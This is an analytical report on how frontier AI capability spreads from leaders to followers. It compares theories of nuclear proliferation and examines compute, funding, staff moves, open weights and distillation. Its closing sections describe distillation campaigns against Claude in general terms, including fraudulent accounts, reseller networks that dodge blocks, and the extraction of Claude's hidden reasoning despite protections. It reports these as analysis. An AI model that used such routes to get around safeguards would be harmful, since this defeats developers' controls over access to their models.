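Political explanations have a different weakness, in that almost any decision can be made to fit one. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons*, complains that scholars often start from a decision to build the bomb and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. He compares three models. In the security model, states respond to foreign threats. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers and politicians promote the bomb because it serves their own interests. In the norms model, the bomb symbolizes a modern state, much as a national airline does for a poor country that doesn't need one.

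India shows how much the choice of model matters. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after fighting a war with India, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The security model seems to explain why India tested, but not why it waited ten years. American intelligence had estimated in 1963 that India could test a weapon within four or five years. The government launched no crash programme after China's test, and officials argued for years about whether India should have a bomb. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the 1974 test with a small circle of advisers and scientists. The defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days before the test and was not asked for an opinion. Gandhi's government was very unpopular at the time, and public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test.

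This evidence favours domestic politics, though Sagan admits it isn't proof, because Gandhi never explained her decision. Dates also weaken South Africa's official account. President F. W. de Klerk attributed the programme to a Soviet threat that had grown with the arrival of Cuban troops in Angola in 1975, but South African scientists had begun preliminary research in 1971.

Sagan thinks the United States built the bomb first because it invested more and made better technical and organisational choices, not because it wanted the bomb more than the other powers fighting the Second World War. This supports the technology explanation of who came first, but leaves some room for the case-specific one.

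After surveying the field, Ogilvie-White concluded that no existing theory satisfactorily explained the spread of nuclear weapons. Researchers had not defined proliferation precisely enough, and governments kept the best evidence secret. Theories based on security left out domestic politics. Historical and sociological accounts covered much more of what happened, but involved so many factors that they could predict almost nothing. She also faulted Meyer for treating states as rational actors.

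Her best example of a failed political forecast is Ukraine, which inherited nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union. In 1993, the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Ukraine would probably keep them because it feared Russia. By November 1994, Ukraine had agreed to give them up in return for American aid and security assurances, so knowing that it faced a threat was not enough to predict what it would do.

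### Predictions for AI

For AI, the three explanations lead to different predictions, which someone could check before knowing the result.

| | Technology | Political and military | Case-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is first | The developer with the most training compute, money and skilled staff | A developer that a threatened or ambitious government backs | A developer whose unusual bet paid off, whatever its rank in resources |
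| Order of followers | The order in which they acquire the inputs and know-how | Developers in threatened states without a reliable ally, then those in protected states | Unstable, with reversals after key people leave or a model disappoints |
| Length of lags | Similar for developers with similar inputs; shorter as chips get cheaper and methods spread | Shorter after a government makes AI a priority; long where it doesn't | Very different even for developers with similar inputs and the same government |
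| Effect of denying inputs | A longer lag, roughly in line with the shortfall, until the follower finds a substitute | A delay that depends on how hard one government enforces the ban and the other works around it | Large for some developers and small for others under the same rules |
| What would count against it | Poorly supplied developers repeatedly beat well-supplied ones | Arrivals bear no relation to threats, alliances or earlier government decisions | Inputs or government policy, measured beforehand, predict most arrivals |

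Some results would fit more than one explanation. The technology explanation predicts that a well-funded American company will come first, but that result also fits the political explanation if the government helped supply the chips or kept them from rivals. It is more informative to compare developers that share one condition but differ in another, such as two companies under the same export controls with very different results.

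The case-specific explanation is the hardest to refute, because every developer has a history that can explain its success afterwards. A fair test is whether knowing that history improves a forecast that already uses inputs and government policy. Nie Rongzhen's management would count as evidence only if an observer could have recognised its importance before China tested its bomb.

Denial can also change what a follower wants. Hymans argues that the unfinished Iraqi reactor Israel bombed in 1981 had posed no real threat, and that the bombing set off Iraq's secret weapons programme. If export controls worked the same way, they would deprive a follower of chips but also give its government a reason to spend more on replacing them.

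### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The most important difference from the nuclear case is that companies build frontier AI to sell it. Nuclear researchers had to explain why so many capable states held back from building weapons, and Meyer found that the reasons were political. A company that could reach the AI frontier has a commercial reason to try, whether or not its government feels threatened. Developers that are already competing have almost no delay before starting, so most of their lag is the time they need to catch up. Technology and management therefore matter more than they did in Meyer's results.

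Governments differ from companies because they can buy access to someone else's model. No state sells nuclear bombs, so the nearest equivalent is an ally's promise of protection. Such promises were the strongest disincentive in Meyer's study, and easy access to foreign AI might similarly make a government less likely to want its own model. The comparison is imperfect because a customer can use a model every day, while a protected state hopes its ally's weapons will never be used.

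AI capability also comes in degrees, whereas Hymans treats the first successful test as the line between having the bomb and not having it. Even that line takes some judgement to draw, since he counts Israel without a test and dates North Korea's success to 2009 because its 2006 test failed. A state that has crossed the line stays a nuclear power as long as it keeps its weapons, but an AI developer that stops improving loses its place at the frontier within months.

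Each time a developer reaches a new level of AI capability, researchers gain another case to study, so they have far more cases than the ten states that have obtained nuclear weapons since 1945. But most of these cases involve the same few companies, often using the same chips and methods, so 20 new models provide much less evidence than 20 independent cases would.

Finally, a finished AI model is easy to copy. Every nuclear state had some outside help, and Sagan notes that even the United States and the Soviet Union benefited from foreign scientists or spies. But a state that steals a bomb design still needs fissile material for each bomb it builds, while someone who copies a model's weights needs only chips to run them on.

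Training the next model still takes a large supply of chips, so chips are the closest equivalent to fissile material. But a bomb with too little fissile material does not explode, while a developer with too few chips can still train a weaker model or take longer to train a good one. Denying chips is therefore more likely to delay a developer than to stop it, whereas a state without fissile material can be kept from getting the bomb at all.

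## Testing the technology explanation: computing power, money and people

If the technology explanation is right, developers with more computing power, money and skilled people should reach each new level of capability sooner. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tests the part about computing power. It uses data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much of the difference in test scores came from training compute and how much from better methods.

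### How the study separates compute from methods

The main test was MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the researchers corrected the scores for lucky guesses. To estimate a model's training compute, they multiplied its number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. They then fitted this equation to the data:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

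Here y is the score as a fraction. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 at a score of 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. Scores follow an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of compute rises, and converting them to log-odds turns that curve into a straight line.

| Term | What it captures | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | More calculations in training | 0.79 log-odds for each tenfold increase |
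| Period | Methods that spread through the whole field | Worth 7.5 times the compute between the first period and the last |
| Developer | One company's lasting advantages, such as its data, its engineers or stronger models to learn from | Worth 2.3 times the compute for DeepSeek and about 61 times for Nvidia, relative to small developers |
| Remainder | Whatever is peculiar to one model | A 41-fold range in efficiency between the 10th and 90th percentiles |

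Suppose a model scores 50%, so its odds of a correct answer are 1 to 1. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2. The new score is 2.2 / 3.2, or about 69%. The same tenfold increase raises a score of 90% only to about 95%.

Dividing any other term by β (0.79) converts it into powers of ten of compute. At equal compute, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) scored 0.69 log-odds higher than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). A developer in the first period would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute, or 10^(0.69/0.79), to match a model from the last.

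The developer term is the "secret sauce" in the paper's title. Microsoft and Nvidia have the largest advantages, and there is weak evidence that developers of smaller models are generally more efficient. By the same conversion, OpenAI's advantage is about tenfold and Anthropic's about ninefold, but the standard errors are so large that either company may have no advantage.

The 41-fold range is among models from the ten main developers, after adjusting for who made each model and when. One company can therefore train two models with very different results per unit of compute.

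### Progress at the frontier and below it

The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%. The best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85% and used about 5,000 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the first score and 88% of the second to compute, and summarise compute's share at the frontier as 80 to 90%.

The share of a score due to compute depends on where one starts counting compute, so the difference between GPT-4.5 and Llama 2 70B is easier to interpret. GPT-4.5 scored 2.5 log-odds higher. Extra compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole improvement, while shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's own advantage over Meta added 0.3. The remainder subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient compared with OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was compared with Meta's.

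Methods mattered much more below the frontier. The compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold among the main developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Followers benefit most, since they are trying to reach a level someone else has already reached.

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for only 32% of the variation in scores, and the remainder for 47%. Among the main developers, compute accounts for 45%. The 80 to 90% figure therefore explains why the best model of early 2025 beat the best of 2023, but it is much less useful for explaining why one developer beats another in the same month, when their compute differs by a factor of two or three instead of 5,000.

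### How far to trust the result

GPT-4.5's compute, about 4 × 10^27 calculations, is an outside estimate. It is eight times the compute of the largest training run that Epoch AI lists as known, for xAI's Grok 4. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, DeepSeek V3 became the best late model, and compute was still the largest contributor. But the published breakdown for that version is inconsistent. Its parts sum to 1.2 log-odds, the stated total is 2.5, and the two models' scores imply about 1.8.

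A more serious problem is that β may be smaller for the models that matter most. It is 0.47 instead of 0.79 for the 61 larger models from major developers, so a tenfold increase in compute raises a score of 50% to about 61%. If this lower value held from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, compute would still contribute the most to the improvement, about two-thirds, but by a much smaller margin. Shared progress would have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 50, instead of 7.5.

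The study also describes an older way of making models. The researchers left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the compute used for answering. When they added these models back, frontier progress depended less on scale, but scale was still the largest factor. Their formula counts parameters and tokens, so it misses the large amounts of reinforcement learning developers have since added. Qian cites an estimate that pre-training is now only a small part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute.

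Relying on one main benchmark seems to be a smaller problem. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, compute accounted for about 75% of performance at the frontier. Shared progress had the same effect as 11 times the compute, and the range between individual models grew to 186-fold, so methods mattered more in mathematics.

### Will more scaling close the gaps or widen them?

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that outspending everyone else brings only a temporary advantage. They compared a frontier developer, whose training budget grows exponentially, with a "meek" one, whose budget stays fixed. The meek developer still improves because chips get cheaper and methods spread. The researchers measured both by validation loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The part of the loss that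 training can remove falls with compute C as

L = A × C^(−α), with α between 0 and 1

Both developers' losses therefore approach the same floor. The gap grows for a while and then shrinks towards zero.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a team that includes all three of those researchers, show that this conclusion depends on the metric. Let P(C) be a model's performance at effective compute C, which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the methods. They call a metric meek if

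P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t grows, for all b > a > 1

where a is the yearly growth of the fixed-budget developer's effective compute and b is the frontier developer's. They call it "mighty" if the gap persists. Every metric with a ceiling is meek, because both developers eventually get close to the ceiling. A metric without one is meek, under mild conditions, only if it grows more slowly than log log C, a function that gains the same small amount each time compute is squared.

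In chess, for example, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so extra compute no longer improves an engine's results against humans. But a stronger engine can still beat a weaker one, so the gap between engines can persist when they play each other.

The same models can even converge on one metric and diverge on another. Fogelson and colleagues assume that hardware efficiency improves 1.36-fold a year, methods improve 2.8-fold and the frontier developer's budget triples. Effective compute then grows about 11-fold a year at the frontier and 3.8-fold on a fixed budget. Both developers start level with GPT-4 in March 2023, and the length of task that a frontier model completes half the time doubles every seven months. Their formulas give these results:

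| | Frontier developer | Fixed-budget developer |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a one-hour task after 4 years | 89% | 56% |
| Success on a one-hour task after 10 years | almost 100% | 97% |
| Task length at 50% success after 4 years | 11 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Task length at 50% success after 10 years | about 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

The gap on the one-hour task shrinks from 33 percentage points to less than three, while the gap in task length grows from ten hours to about seven years of full-time work. These are simplified trends, and the ten-year figures are not forecasts.

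The lag in time grows whichever metric one uses. In this example, the fixed-budget developer follows the frontier's path at 55% of its speed, so it is 1.8 years behind after four years and 4.5 after ten. Real followers have done better. UK AISI found, for example, that open-weight models' lag in computer attacks had shortened. This suggests that followers' budgets are growing too, or that they get something from the leaders beyond the methods everyone shares.

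The right metric depends on what the capability is for. A criminal who needs a working attack on one browser only has to cross a fixed threshold. Followers catch up on that measure, so withholding chips would only delay them, but even a tiny lead matters when a contract always goes to the best model. Fogelson and colleagues also assume that new methods reach everyone equally. If leaders kept their methods secret, followers would catch up more slowly.

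### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers had at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The last column shows their order on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in December 2026.

| Developer | Computing power, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Place in December 2026 |
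|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | second |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | third |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | first |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | below third |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | below third |

The three developers with the most computing power took the top three places a year later. With five developers, the chance of picking the right three by luck is one in ten, so this is modest evidence for the technology explanation. Computing power did not predict the order of the three, since Anthropic came first with about two-thirds of OpenAI's capacity.

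The result also depends on the date. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports scores from September 2026 on an older version of the index: 66 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 62 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta was ahead of OpenAI even though it had little more than half of OpenAI's computing power.

The results of Mertens and colleagues suggest that the order is so unstable because one unusually good or bad model can easily outweigh the differences in computing power among the leaders. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much computing power as SpaceXAI. If their training runs differed by the same factor, OpenAI would gain 0.36 log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 59%. The 41-fold range between efficient and inefficient models corresponds to 1.27 log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 78%.

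These estimates are uncertain and already old. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that developers rarely disclose what chips they have, so Epoch AI often infers this from electricity use and spending. The ranges for Google and Meta are especially wide because both companies also use their chips for much besides frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025.

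Anthropic has been growing fastest. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. The Indian Express's *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* reports that the company expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power this year. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Some of Anthropic's lead in December may therefore reflect chips that arrived after Epoch AI made its estimates.

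Chip ownership is a much worse guide to who leads in AI than chip use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, but only Google is among the top three developers. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent much of their capacity to others, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Amazon's own model, Ergo, was months behind the frontier at release.

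### Does computing power predict the Chinese lag?

China has perhaps 2 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.7 million by counting chips, including smuggled ones and those that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers, and 2.8 million by adding up the work the chips must be doing. The lower figure of 2 million follows from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total. OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as China's entire AI industry, according to one estimate in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*.

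A simple calculation turns a shortage of compute into a lag. Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and shared methods add a factor of about 2.8, the rate that Fogelson and colleagues use. The leader's effective compute therefore grows 14-fold a year. A follower with equally good methods but k times less compute is behind by

lag in years = ln k / ln 14

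Under the formula, a developer with a third of the leader's compute lags by five months, and one with a tenth lags by ten and a half. The best estimate of the Chinese lag in general capability is about five months, so the formula fits only if a leading Chinese developer has a third of OpenAI's compute.

A third of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 580,000 H100-equivalents, or between a fifth and nearly a third of China's total AI computing capacity. Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Tencent and many other companies share China's supply, so a start-up such as Moonshot probably has much less. Computing power correctly predicts that Chinese developers are behind, but it probably predicts too long a lag.

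The calculation estimates the size of a developer's training runs from its total computing capacity, which could be wrong by a large factor. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers. A follower may also need fewer experiments if the leader has already shown what works, leaving more of its compute for the final training run. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the accounts of two Chinese developers. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai did not.

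### What a frontier model costs

According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data, the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. That is roughly a doubling every year. Good models can cost much less. Anthropic said in a statement posted by Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

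The final training run is a small part of the cost of staying at the frontier. Developers also pay for experiments, failed attempts and smaller models, and Epoch AI found that final runs take up a minority of research computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier.

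The need for this much money keeps most companies out, but having it doesn't guarantee success. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a Second Thoughts commentary from the second quarter of 2026, counts five companies that have been able to spend billions of dollars on a leading model and judges that three of them had little to show for it. Wealth is also a poor guide to how the leading companies rank. Google and Meta can pay for data centres out of established businesses, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on investors, lenders and rented chips.

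### Success also brings computing power

Mertens and colleagues take each developer's compute as given and do not explain who obtains it. Revenue from a good model can pay for the next one. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, to $16.3 billion, while serving those customers cost $2.4 billion. Its total computing costs fell as a share of sales, from 251% in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026).

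Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* argues that a developer with a better model can also outbid its rivals for computing power, because it earns more from each chip. For example, SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI, but it rents part of its computing capacity, which was 1.7 gigawatts in September 2026, to Anthropic, a competitor. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) puts the payments at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything in the contract.

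This makes the match between computing power and rank harder to interpret. The table of five developers uses capacity from a year before the results, so the success of the December models can't have paid for those chips. But earlier successes could have, or good management could have produced both the models and the contracts. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its computing power today partly reflects what investors and suppliers thought of the company in 2025.

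### People

Headcount predicts little. DeepSeek has stayed within months of the frontier with a small fraction of Anthropic's staff.

Which companies a few leading researchers move to may matter more than the total number of researchers. Epoch AI suggests that such moves help developers with little compute keep up, because the researchers bring what they learned at a richer company. Moves can also create a new leader, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. But the old employer keeps its knowledge when a researcher leaves, so moves should narrow gaps more often than they reverse them, unless the old employer depended on that person's judgement.

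The regression cannot isolate the effect of staff carrying methods to rivals. A method that only one company knows counts towards that company's developer term, but it counts as shared progress once departing staff have spread it. A proper test would record when leading researchers changed companies and check whether their new employers then got better results from the same amount of compute.

Meta's case shows how hard it is to separate the effect of people from that of the other inputs. Meta had about a million H100-equivalents but failed to produce a leading general-purpose model, which Second Thoughts blamed on dysfunction and turnover among Meta's leaders. A few months later, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was four points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Better management could explain the recovery, but so could the computing power Meta already had.

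## Testing the technology explanation: how know-how reaches followers

Mertens and colleagues estimated that, between 2022 and early 2025, methods shared across the whole field improved models as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have. Their regression measures how much know-how spread, but not whether it spread through publications, proof that something works, staff moves, open weights, distillation or theft.

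### How other developers matched GPT-3

The best-documented case is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in May 2020. Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, spent much of 2022 finding out who had matched it and how. He studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarises his results.

Seven months after GPT-3 came out, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had a better model called Gopher. Meta needed 23 months to produce OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3. Cottier counted a copy as successful if it had the same design and scored within 2% of the original, and OPT-175B only just passed. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to copy GPT-3 but failed.

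Most of the developers that matched GPT-3 made modest changes to published methods and trained their own models, rather than trying to copy GPT-3. Cottier calls this route incremental research. He found nine such models from before OPT-175B, and none of their developers had made the weights widely available. He was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind came from a company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership with one.

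| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Total computing cost, with experiments and failed attempts | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Newer chips, up to six times more efficient than those used for GPT-3, account for much of the fall in cost. Even so, Cottier concluded that access to compute was the biggest obstacle for followers, ahead of expertise. Data and knowledge of the methods were minor obstacles, because data was cheap by comparison and most of the methods were public.

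DeepMind and Google were exceptions. They already had the compute, data and engineers, and lacked only the insight that a very large language model would be so useful. After GPT-3 showed this, they built their own.

Cottier's cost estimates are rough. He puts the total cost of GPT-3 between $15 million and $130 million, and he warns that he generalised from a few cases of one kind of model. The conditions he described have also changed since 2022, when an open-weight model had taken 23 months to match GPT-3. The best open-weight model is now about three months behind the closed frontier.

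### Published methods

A publication can pass on anything from a general idea to working code, and anyone can use it the same day. Publishing helps weaker developers most. Cottier estimated that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by two months but Meta by only two weeks. Publishing all of a model's training settings saved a developer who copied the model about 8% of the computing cost.

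A follower with little compute may gain almost nothing from some published methods, including a leader's best idea. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that improve efficiency at every scale from methods that help disproportionately at large scale. An Epoch AI article on the work gives the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as an example of the second kind. At large scale, using it is equivalent to having 10 to 50 times the compute. In the researchers' tests, the methods that depended on scale brought little benefit, and some made results worse.

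Cottier gave a 70% chance that the leading developers would publish less, and they have. OpenAI, for example, has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still publish detailed reports on their models, so leaders can now learn more from followers' publications than followers can learn from leaders'. If publications were the main channel, this secrecy should have lengthened the lags. But the lags have shrunk, so followers must have gained more from other channels, or from larger budgets, than they lost to this secrecy.

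### Proof that something works

Knowing that a method works saves a follower from using compute on methods that don't. Cottier estimated that without OpenAI's papers, it would have taken another six months for anyone else to discover GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind them, with a range of one to 18 months. A developer can delay the spread of this knowledge by keeping a model secret, but it can't sell the model without revealing what it does. Cottier estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine.

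Reasoning models are a more recent example. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1 but hid its full reasoning and the details of its training method. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, 130 days later and published its training method. However, the US government says that DeepSeek had been distilling American models since late 2024, so DeepSeek may have had help beyond o1's example.

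### Experienced staff

Staff can bring a new employer knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. Cottier's estimates show that experience can substitute for money. A developer with a total computing budget of about $2 million could have copied GPT-3 only with talent and hardware found at the top three to seven laboratories. With $10 million, it could have afforded more mistakes and would have needed only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them.

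Hiring the leader's researchers is also one of the few ways followers can gain know-how before the leader releases anything. A researcher who leaves in the middle of a project knows what the old employer is trying and whether it seems to work. Confidentiality agreements may limit what the researcher can say, but the researcher still knows which approaches are worth trying. It is hard to measure how fast know-how spreads this way, because the new employer has no reason to record what the researcher taught it.

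### Why falling costs do not close the gap

Better methods and cheaper chips both reduce the cost of reaching a given level of capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine them in one equation:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into calculations and f_a converts calculations into performance. Both improve over time. The number of calculations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, and the number needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. At these rates, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about 13-fold in two years.

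The reduction has two effects. The access effect lets more developers afford a fixed level of performance. The performance effect gives each developer, including the leader, better performance for the same money.

Suppose that costs fall tenfold every two years, a leader spends $100 million on each model and a follower spends $10 million:

| | Now | In two years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of today's frontier level | $100 million | $10 million |
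| The follower's $10 million buys | a model well below the frontier | today's frontier level |
| The leader's $100 million buys | today's frontier level | a model that would cost $1 billion now |

If neither changes its budget, the follower reaches today's frontier in two years, but the leader has advanced by then, so the lag stays at two years. If both triple their spending every year, the leader still spends ten times as much as the follower, but the lag falls to about one year because both pass through each level faster.

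The example assumes that both developers learn about better methods at the same time. A leader that keeps its methods secret will be further ahead than the table suggests. A follower can do better than the table suggests if it gets help from the leader's models.

Fogelson and colleagues point out that a rich developer can also use more computing to run its model on each task. They note, however, that the returns to this extra computing have so far diminished sharply on METR's measure of task length, which limits the advantage.

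### Open weights

Open weights give followers a finished model for a tiny fraction of the cost of training one. In 2022, Cottier estimated that someone running BLOOM, an open-weight model of GPT-3's size, could generate 150 million English words in a day for $240 of computing.

Developers can also build on an open-weight model. In November 2023, the Chinese start-up 01.AI, then eight months old, topped a ranking of open models. Its system drew on Meta's LLaMA, according to The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*. Its founder, Lee Kai-Fu, said that using open technology was standard practice and that the company had trained its model from scratch on its own data. When OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, programmers there mostly turned to Meta's open models, according to Tobin's *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*.

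Meta's models no longer play that role, since the best open-weight model is now Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot can't catch up by downloading a model weaker than its own. A newcomer can save years by building on Kimi K3.1 Pro, but will still start about three months behind the frontier.

### What distillation passes on

NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes a small example of distillation at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

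A follower can get grades and reasoning from a stronger model, not just answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude to score answers against a set of criteria for reinforcement learning, and asked it to write out the reasoning behind completed answers. A model trained on that reasoning can learn the steps of a solution as well as the result.

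Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, it reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and Claude's answer. MiniMax accounted for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower can therefore start collecting answers for distillation almost as soon as a model goes on sale, although it still has to train its own model on them.

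In its next report, in September, Anthropic gave much higher numbers. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude and shown the customers Claude's answers. This would give a developer strong answers to real customers' questions. SenseTime, another Chinese company, allegedly bought Claude transcripts from data vendors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

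### How much of the catching-up distillation explains

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training cost left out the cost of data it had obtained through distillation. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that Beijing directed them.

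Beijing rejected the accusations, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. At talks with the US Commerce Department in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, NDTV reports. They said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

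Distillation is a standard technique, and Anthropic says that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. The American complaint is about fraudulent accounts and breaches of the terms of service, which matter legally but don't change how much distillation helped followers.

A US official told Reuters that Washington believed industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told the news agency that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

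The number of exchanges shows how hard a developer tried, but not how much it gained. Measuring the gain would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the developers could easily do. The indirect evidence is mixed. Anthropic says the campaigns it reported in February targeted coding, the use of software tools and long independent tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro is strong in these same areas, with the top score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in late October, and much weaker on difficult exam questions. But Moonshot's own reinforcement learning could produce the same pattern. Copying alone is also unlikely to explain the Terminal-Bench result, since no other model on that ranking scored higher.

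More distillation also doesn't reliably produce a better model. Alibaba made over six times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot did between May and July, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July. Much of that traffic probably came too late to affect K3, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Both sides also have an interest in their answer. Anthropic supports export controls and argues that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed. Chinese developers would prefer to credit their own engineers. The evidence shows that distillation helped, probably a good deal, but not that it was the main cause.

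### Does blocking distillation slow followers?

Anthropic has built software that looks for signs of distillation, such as thousands of similar requests spread across coordinated accounts. It also shares technical clues with other developers and vets applicants for certain accounts more carefully. The three US agencies suggested going further by giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and never know.

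Distillers have found ways around such measures. Resellers open new accounts when a developer closes old ones, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When a developer blocked one route, the distillers' systems automatically switched to another, according to the US agencies. Infobae reports that Moonshot also found a way to extract Claude's reasoning despite protections designed to prevent it.

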